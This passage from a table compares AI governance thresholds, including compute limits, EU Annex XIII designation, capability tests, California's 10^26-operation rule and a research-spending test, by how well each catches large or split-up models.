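| Threshold tied to the largest run; proposal | Missed more often as runs grow | Each part can grow with the frontier | No new evidence |
| Effective compute; proposal for law, used inside companies | Covered if the measurement is sound | Joined model covered; separate models need a joint test | An unexpectedly strong model can raise suspicion |
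| Designation under Annex XIII; in force in the EU | Covered if it matches the most advanced models | Joined model covered; unclear for separate models | Possible without knowing the parts, if the Commission has other evidence |
| Capability tests for every model; proposal | Covered | Covered if the test includes the whole system | Strength may show, unless the developer manipulates the test |
| Revenue test combined with 10^26 operations; in force in California | Missed below 10^26 | No help if every model counts separately and stays below | No new evidence |
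| $1 billion in research spending; proposal | Covered only if the company is large enough | Covered within one company or group | Harder within one group; no help with independent companies |
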